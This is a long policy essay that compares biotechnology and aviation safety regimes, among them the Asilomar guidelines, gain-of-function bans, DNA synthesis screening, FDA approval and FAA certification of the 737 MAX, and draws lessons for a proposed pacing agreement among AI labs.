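By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, as well as experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

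In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Scientists were still not to attempt a few of the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

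Several conditions made the moratorium easier to keep. It lasted about seven months and covered a narrow set of experiments. Few laboratories had the skills to do them, and several of the people most able to break the moratorium had signed the letter. They also gave up little money, since Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. But the technique was already attracting commercial interest, and Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause.

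The dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978. Scientists may accept a limit more readily if they have seen earlier limits relaxed when the evidence supported it.

### Why the guidelines bound universities but not companies

NIH had no general power to regulate biology, but it could attach conditions to its grants. A university that broke the guidelines risked losing NIH money for its other recombinant DNA research as well as for the offending project. The guidelines are still "a term and condition of award" (NIH, 2026), but NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards.

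NIH did sometimes use this power. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his funding, and he stepped down as head of his department.

NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA guidelines by withdrawing grants, but it had no such power over companies that took no grants. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none of them. NIH instead invited companies to submit their projects for confidential review, and the large drug companies generally said that they followed the guidelines. They had good reason to, because an accident at a company that had ignored the guidelines could have led to lawsuits and revived the bills. Some cities didn't want to rely on voluntary compliance, and in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made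 the guidelines compulsory for everyone doing recombinant DNA work there.

The race to make human insulin in bacteria showed how such rules can favor competitors whose methods fall outside them. NIH required very strict containment for work with human DNA, so in 1978 a team from Harvard flew to a British military laboratory to do its experiments. Genentech and its partners built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human tissue, so the strictest rules did not apply to them, and they won the race that year. Genentech broke no rule, and its method had other advantages, but AI labs would have the same incentive to find work that fell just outside a definition of "capabilities research".

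In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by using a carrier for the insulin gene that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the resulting material, but the public learned about the violation only months later, from a magazine.

### Pausing research on dangerous viruses

In 2011 two rival teams, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such work in January 2012, and then extended it to just over a year. But both teams had already finished the experiments that caused the alarm, and they published their results during the pause, so neither had to let the other get ahead.

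The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped funding for experiments that might make influenza or the viruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous, and encouraged privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but NIH later allowed 10 to continue. In December 2017 NIH ended the pause and introduced an extra review for the riskiest proposals.

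Funding conditions only deter people who expect someone to check. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, had passed NIH money to a laboratory in Wuhan, China, for research on bat viruses. It sent NIH a progress report almost two years late. In January 2025, more than five years after the missed deadline, the US health department barred it from federal funding for five years, partly over its failures to report. Such a ban can destroy an organisation that depends on grants, but a pacing agreement would need a much faster penalty.

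### What the 2025 order has done so far

In May 2025 President Trump's order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a germ significantly more harmful, for example by helping it spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that a 2024 oversight policy was to take effect the day after the order. Universities had already prepared for that policy.

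Trump gave officials 120 days to replace that policy, but they took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then turned the suspension into a ban on federal funding. NIH director Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition of such work.

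Enforcement under the new policy works roughly like this:

1. Researchers who want federal money state in writing whether their project could be dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. Their institution confirms the statement.
3. An independent body reviews borderline projects. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is safe.
4. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The government can treat one researcher's violation as the whole institution's.

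The fourth step gives a university a strong reason to police its own staff. Universities that receive federal money must also report gain-of-function work that others pay for, so the policy reaches some privately funded research. But a company with no federal funding can continue such work. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need a new law to stop everyone.

The ban has also stopped some work with no obvious danger. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 were to stay paused, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the pause lasts until agencies have issued instructions and set up the review body. The policy gives two different deadlines for the instructions, mid-November 2026 in one part and mid-January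 2027 in another.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad banned categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A pacing agreement could run into the same problem if it required labs to stop "dangerous" research before defining the term.

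### One scientist ignored a consensus

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

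He Jiankui had kept the project largely secret, and a Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethical review papers. Several American scientists had known about his plans or suspected them. Some urged him to stop, but none alerted the public, and there was no obvious authority for them to report him to. A pacing agreement should at least specify where employees and outside researchers can report their suspicions.

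The consensus carried no penalty, and neither did the Chinese guidelines that had prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

In the five years after He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, nobody else announced such a birth. The threat of prison may have deterred some people, and the near-universal condemnation of him must have deterred others, since he had expected fame. But other scientists also had little to gain by following him, because the medical benefit was doubtful and the twins gave him no lead that they had to match. If one AI lab secretly broke a pacing agreement and got a much better model, its rivals would feel far more pressure to do the same.

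### DNA companies that check their customers

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence. In 2002 scientists showed that they could make poliovirus this way. Private organisations responded by developing software that companies could voluntarily use to screen orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

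In 2009 leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Members do four things:

1. They compare each gene that a customer orders with a database of dangerous germs and toxins.
2. If the software finds a match, an expert decides whether it matters. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
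3. They check who the customer is and, for a worrying order, why the customer wants it.
4. They keep records, refuse orders they can't justify and alert the authorities to suspicious ones.

Competition nearly produced a weaker standard. Earlier in 2009, two suppliers had proposed a cheaper, software-only check, while a rival group of mostly German companies wanted experts to review any matches the software found. After criticism of the cheaper plan, the consortium adopted expert review.

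These companies compete directly, so the consortium is better evidence about AI labs than a pause among professors. But its members gave up very little, because almost all their customers are legitimate and a company that screens can sell as much DNA as before and improve its technology as fast as it likes. The suppliers, like the nuclear utilities, would also all suffer if one of them helped cause a disaster.

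### The advantage of not screening

The consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but new suppliers have entered the market since it first gave that figure. Even if the estimate is still right, a customer refused by every member can try the companies that hold the other 20%. The consortium can expel a member but has no power over a company that never joined.

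Suppliers that don't screen can also charge less. Suppose it costs a company $90 to make a piece of DNA and $3 to screen the order. A rival that skips screening has costs about 3% lower. If better machines reduce the cost of making the DNA to $30 and screening still costs $3, the rival's advantage grows to 9%. Nonprofits now offer free screening software, but companies still have to pay experts and check customers.

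Tests of the system have been discouraging. In 2023 researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered harmless fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that screening software had missed many toxins redesigned by AI. The software's makers worked together on a fix, and the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work.

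An inspector can check a DNA supplier's screening by placing a test order, but there is no equally simple way to check whether an AI lab is observing a waiting period.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) work for Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to prevent pandemics. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they set a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The first target counts companies, while the consortium's 80% measures capacity, so large suppliers could meet the consortium's figure even if many small ones screened nothing.

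### From voluntary screening to a mandate

American officials moved slowly towards making screening compulsory. In 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published voluntary guidance, which it updated in 2023 (HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*). The White House went further in April 2024 with a framework under which scientists with federal research money would have to buy from suppliers that screened (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

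They published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded scientists will have to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test suppliers, which until now have mostly declared their own compliance. Scientists who break the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

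*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he also warned that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money for it.

The policy doesn't cover private customers, so a supplier that serves only private companies gains nothing from screening, and one that also has federally funded customers may still do better by not screening. Suppose a supplier makes a 10% profit on its sales before screening, and screening every order would cost 3% of sales. Screening everyone to keep its federally funded customers pays only if they account for more than 30% of its sales.

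This is why several suppliers have asked for a law. NTI reports that major US companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole American market. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it. Three months later, these executives made a similar argument about the AI industry.

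A supplier that already screens has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay for screening too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture among the risks. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), which draws on interviews with suppliers, argues that uniform standards would help prevent capture. Uniform standards remove the unfair advantage of companies that skip screening, as long as small suppliers can afford to comply.

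By November 2026 bills were pending in both houses of Congress. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026). Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

### How drug approval changed the default

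In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Thalidomide made the weakness of this system obvious. The sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, and each request restarted the review period. The company contacted the FDA about 50 times to press for approval, but Kelsey held out until doctors abroad had discovered the harm.

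The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 made companies wait, however long it took, for the FDA to actively approve a drug before they could sell it. Companies also had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and the FDA gained more control over trials on people.

The law also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found about 1,000 ineffective. Companies lost products that had made money for years, which rarely happens under voluntary standards.

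### What a company has to prove

Before testing a drug on people, a company normally tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the FDA its results and a plan for trials, and has to wait 30 days in case the agency objects. The trials usually have three phases. These figures are the FDA's general guide.

| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
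| 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug seems to work, and look for side effects | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Confirm that it works, and find less common side effects | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

At these rates, about 6 or 7 in every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The FDA then aims to review a standard new drug application in about a year, or a priority one in about eight months.

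Drug trials have an advantage over AI safety tests because the company and the FDA can agree beforehand on what to measure, such as how many patients have a heart attack, and then compare people who take the drug with people who don't. Without a comparable test, an approval process for AI modeled on the FDA's would mostly delay releases.

Regulators need to keep monitoring drugs after approval because even good trials miss some side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 5,000, there is a 55% chance that nobody in a group of 3,000 will have it. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a longer trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

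### The cost of waiting

Researchers at Tufts University estimated in 2024 that each day of delay costs a company about $500,000 in lost sales of a typical drug, plus $40,000 for running the trial. A six-month delay would then cost nearly $100 million. Patents make delays more costly, because they usually expire 20 years after the application, whether or not the drug is on sale. Since 1984, however, companies have been able to recover up to five years of the patent time lost to trials and review.

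Delay also harms patients. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell from about 42 a year before the 1962 law to 16 a year afterwards. He blamed the law for most of the fall. Others have pointed out that the decline began before the law and also happened in other countries.

It is hard to know how many people died because of this delay. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Soon afterwards doctors found that it could damage patients' eyes and other organs, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Practolol may well have saved more people than it harmed, but the example shows why critics and defenders of the delay can both point to people who were harmed.

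The FDA responded to complaints about delay, particularly from people with AIDS, by creating faster approval routes for drugs that treat serious diseases. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews became much quicker. Companies now pay for a large share of the FDA's work on drugs, but they can't choose their reviewer or withhold the fee if they dislike the decision. AI labs could fund evaluators in a similar way.

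### Why drug companies wait for their rivals' regulator

Drug approval restrains commercial competitors better than research pauses or DNA screening because a company can't earn much by cheating. Companies rely on doctors, pharmacies and insurers to sell drugs, so they could hardly sell an unapproved one in secret. The FDA can have the drug seized, and prosecutors can charge the people responsible. Newcomers and foreign companies also need approval to sell to Americans. A company that waits for approval can then sell a patented drug without competition from direct copies.

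Companies can still lie to the regulator. In 2013 the American arm of Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to selling substandard drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. A former employee, Dinesh Thakur, had reported the company in 2005 and received about $48 million of the settlement. AI researchers could lose a lot in company shares by reporting a breach, but a reward this large might persuade them to do it anyway.

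Drug companies once made something close to a pacing agreement. In September 2020, many people feared that Trump would push for a Covid-19 vaccine before the election. That month, nine competing vaccine makers jointly pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Russia had already approved its own vaccine, and China had begun vaccinating some people, without waiting for phase 3 results. The companies kept their promise anyway, and the FDA authorised the first of their vaccines in December.

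The vaccine makers' pledge is the best example in biotechnology of rivals publicly accepting the same safety threshold during a race. But the FDA was going to require much the same evidence, so a company had little to gain by breaking the pledge. Russia couldn't take their American customers by moving first either, because its vaccine would also have needed the FDA's permission. The pledge made an existing rule more credible, but it doesn't show that the companies would have waited without that rule.

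Drug approval also doesn't limit competition in the laboratory. Companies compete to discover molecules and rush to begin trials, and the FDA has no reason to slow them down, because an unapproved drug can't help invent the next one. Since an unreleased AI model can help develop its successor, requiring models to pass safety checks before release would do less for AI than drug approval does for medicine.

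Congress has usually needed a disaster to pass such laws. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 other senators had badly weakened his bill. In July the *Washington Post* reported how close thalidomide had come to being sold in American pharmacies. Congress then strengthened the bill, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

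## How does aviation hold competing manufacturers to a safety threshold?

Aircraft manufacturers, like drug companies, need government approval before they can sell a new product. In January 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also stopped Boeing from speeding up production of the 737 MAX until the company fixed its quality problems. This is the closest case in these industries to a regulator slowing a company down until its safety work catches up.

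The 737 MAX is also a warning about approval. The FAA had certified the aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people.

### From application to first flight with passengers

Approving a completely new type of airliner can take five to nine years. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases:

1. The manufacturer describes the aircraft and applies for approval of the design and the factory.
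2. The FAA decides which rules the design has to meet, and writes special conditions for features that the existing rules don't cover.
3. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that it meets each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA has to accept the plan.
4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality system.
5. The manufacturer tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. FAA inspectors check the prototypes and oversee flight tests.
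6. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
7. The FAA issues a production certificate, which lets the manufacturer build copies of that design.

Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a company with a production certificate can get the airworthiness certificate without proving anything further about the design.

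The second and third phases would be the most useful for AI labs to copy. The company and the regulator agree on what counts as passing before anyone runs the test, so neither can change the threshold after seeing the result.

The FAA can also act after approval. If it finds a danger in aircraft already in service, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify them. Airlines usually get weeks or months to comply, but an emergency directive can ground a fleet at once. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that the agency grounded about 171 aircraft the next day. It studied the results of the first 40 inspections before it approved a procedure for returning the rest to service, less than three weeks after the accident.

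### One in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts a design's possible failures by their consequences and gives each class a maximum frequency.

| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Roughly how often it may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
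| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours |

The last number comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s, British officials writing rules for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. They guessed that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. Then they assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. Regulators have kept this limit because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe.

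No manufacturer could confirm by flying that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. To be 95% sure, it would need about three billion hours without that failure, or roughly 340,000 years in a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and only the loss of two sensors is dangerous. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit.

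This calculation holds only if the sensors fail independently. If one failure in every 100 has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes. With very narrow exceptions, it also rejects any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It warns that meeting the numerical threshold is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

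AI labs would find the independence problem much harder. A lab that uses one copy of a model to monitor another can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail, because the copies have the same faults.

### Why skipping a step doesn't pay

A federal statute, *§ 44711. Prohibitions and exemption*, bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without an airworthiness certificate. A federal regulation, *§ 91.203 Civil aircraft*, requires the certificate to be on board. A manufacturer could build an unapproved airliner, but no airline could use it. Manufacturers also can't collect the full price before delivery, according to American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase*, so an aircraft they can't deliver mostly costs them money.

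Boeing waited years under this system for approval of its 737 MAX 10. It introduced the aircraft in 2017, the year the competing Airbus A321neo entered service, and later told investors to expect the first delivery in 2023. The FAA did not approve it until 20 October 2026. By then Boeing had 1,555 outstanding orders for the MAX 10, more than 30% of its total for the 737 MAX, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026).

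The FAA's review of the smaller MAX 7 took almost a decade. Xinhua's *U.S. aviation authority certifies Boeing 737 MAX-7 after nearly decade-long review* (2026) reports that before certifying the plane, the FAA made Boeing give pilots clearer warnings and stop the engine inlet from overheating, because the heat could have weakened the structure around it.

A pacing agreement would not have this kind of hold over a lab, because a lab can use an unapproved model for research as soon as training ends. But even in aviation, a company can gain by persuading the regulator that a step is unnecessary or by doing one badly without the regulator noticing, and Boeing did both with the first 737 MAX.

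### How the 737 MAX won approval

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, which updated its most popular airliner with more efficient engines. The following July American Airlines, long a Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. Within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737 instead.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

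Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which airlines found expensive. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Boeing got the FAA's consent to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots didn't know it existed.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. The rating mattered because only a "catastrophic" one would have ruled out relying on a single sensor. Yet in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. In 2016 it made MCAS about four times as powerful, and important FAA officials did not learn of the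 change.

They might have learned of it if they had done more of the checking themselves. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who check compliance on the agency's behalf but are paid by the manufacturer. The FAA says that it has used delegation since the 1920s, that European regulators have similar programmes, and that it has never let companies certify their own aircraft. It spent about five years certifying the MAX, and its pilots tested MCAS in flight. But about 45 FAA employees oversaw a Boeing certification unit of roughly 1,500 people. In a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

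### Two crashes and a 20-month grounding

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

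The fix was still unfinished on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most other countries had done so.

American airlines could not fly the MAX again until the FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once each time the nose rose too high, and the FAA required simulator training after all. Boeing had also built about 450 aircraft that it couldn't deliver. The crisis cost it roughly $20 billion, many times more than it could have saved by avoiding the training.

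The official reviews agreed on most of the facts but not on how bad the system was:

- A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA in fragments, so nobody at the agency had assessed its full effect on the aircraft.
- A committee that the US transportation secretary appointed defended delegation. It thought that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.
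- The House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its concealment of information from the FAA and pilots, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the agency.

The House committee has the better argument. Its investigators noted that both Boeing and the FAA had considered the aircraft compliant, so a design could pass certification and still lead to two crashes in five months. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by approving a series of small changes to a model without testing how they work together.

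The FAA withdrew Boeing's delegated authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (FAA, 2025). From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates on alternating weeks. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the FAA restored Boeing's authority for new aircraft of both types in July 2026, after an eight-month review. The agency can therefore withdraw a company's authority to check its own work without closing the company, and return that authority in stages. AI labs that now assess their own models have no comparable delegated authority that a regulator could withdraw.

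### A speed limit for Boeing

The 737 MAX panel that blew out in January 2024 was missing four key bolts, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025). The design was sound, but workers had not followed it. The FAA (2024) responded on 24 January by barring any increase in 737 MAX production, or any additional production lines, until it was "satisfied that the quality control issues uncovered during this process are resolved". This limited Boeing to 38 of the aircraft a month.

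The FAA named no date and no single test. It gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan covering training, simpler work instructions, supplier oversight and internal audits. Senior officials then met the company every week to review performance figures such as hours spent redoing work and the number of jobs mechanics had left unfinished when an aircraft moved to the next station.

| Date | Monthly limit | What came before the change |
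|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | The panel accident |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA inspections of the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | A trial at the new rate and a final FAA review |

Boeing plans to raise 737 MAX production in steps of five aircraft a month, about six months apart, according to AviationPros' *FAA approves Boeing's next Max production increase, CEO Ortberg says*. It is aiming for 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*) and eventually 63. To get there, it needs a new production line at Everett, in Washington state. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the FAA has added the 737 to Everett's production certificate, but that Boeing must still complete an audit before it can deliver aircraft from the line.

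The FAA's limit on 737 MAX production put far more financial pressure on Boeing than a fine. *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* (Yamat and Funk, 2025) reports that the agency also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. If each 737 MAX sells for $50 million, those fines would equal about 6% of the price of one aircraft, while building 38 a month instead of 42 would postpone $200 million of revenue every month.

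*Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls the cap unprecedented. A pacing agreement could use several of its features. The FAA could easily count the aircraft, especially while it was issuing every airworthiness certificate itself. Boeing could keep working and earning. Boeing also knew that better performance would raise the limit, whereas a lab under a fixed research compute cap gets no extra compute for being careful.

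But the cap has not had to hold back a company ready to go much faster, because for much of the time Boeing's own factories have limited it more than the FAA has. Boeing's output fell well below 38 in 2024, partly because of a strike of almost eight weeks, and reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025. In September 2026, four months after the FAA had agreed to 47, Boeing was still struggling to reach that rate steadily because it couldn't make wings fast enough (Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*).

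The cap also limited production of an existing design, while Boeing's engineers remained free to develop new ones. The closest AI equivalent would be a limit on how many customers a lab could serve with its current model. A cap on research compute would do almost the opposite, because it would restrict work on new models.

The cap also did not apply to Airbus, which delivered 766 airliners in 2024 compared with Boeing's 348. Limiting only one company seems fair when that company has bad quality control. In AI, though, a rule that slowed only the lab with a known fault would help its rivals pull ahead and give every lab a reason to hide its faults.

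A regulator can also come to depend on the company it is supposed to restrain. In May 2026 Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, said that "it's important for the country that Boeing is successful", according to the Miami Herald. He was comfortable with Boeing building 47 aircraft a month and expected further increases. He may have judged the factory correctly, but officials who want American labs to stay ahead of China would feel the same pressure not to restrain them.

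### How competing airlines share their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in response. It works roughly like this:

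1. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes or sees a mistake sends a confidential report to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish anyone.
2. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and warns airlines or the FAA about urgent dangers.
3. If the FAA later learns of the violation from someone else, it normally waives the penalty for a person who reported within ten days. This doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

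The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over in 1976. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

Companies also share data. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and set out to cut the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 80% in ten years. Its members study accidents and flight data, agree on the most promising improvements, and adopt them voluntarily. A related programme collects data from most US airlines and removes their names, so each airline can compare its record with the average but not with a particular rival's.

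By 2008 the fatality risk had fallen by 83%. The FAA credits the team's work, newer aircraft and new regulations, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from cooperation. Between February 2009 and January 2025 no accident involving a US passenger airline killed more than one person.

That run ended when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. Investigators searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come fairly close near the airport, including 85 when they had come dangerously close. These records were available before the collision, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had acted on them.

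AI labs could set up a similar system for sharing incidents with little antitrust risk. Removing names would protect labs less than it protects airlines, since anyone in the industry could probably guess which of five labs had reported an unusual fault. An airline also gives up almost nothing by reporting a near miss, so the success of these programmes is weak evidence that rivals would accept a limit on their pace.

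### Holding countries to the same standard

An airline that its own government supervises badly can crash anywhere it flies. Under a 1944 treaty, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, recognise one another's certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Since 1999 ICAO has audited whether governments have the laws, inspectors and procedures to enforce those standards. It publishes the results but can't punish anyone.

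The United States and the European Union can press other countries to meet safety standards because those countries' airlines want to fly there. Since 1992 the FAA has rated whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO standards. If a country fails, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico failed in May 2021 and did not regain its rating until September 2023, so its airlines lost more than two years of growth in their most important foreign market, although the FAA's complaint was about the Mexican government.

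The European Union goes further and publishes a list of banned airlines. In June 2025 the list had 169 airlines, 142 of them banned because 17 countries supervised their airlines badly. The EU banned all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007 and didn't take the last of them off the list until 2018.

Both systems give well-run airlines a reason to demand better regulation at home. A coalition of countries could similarly bar foreign AI labs from selling in its members' markets unless the labs' home governments enforced a common limit. This would hurt a lab that needed foreign customers, but it would have much less effect on an open-weight developer, whose models people can download anyway, or on a lab that mainly wanted to use its model for research.

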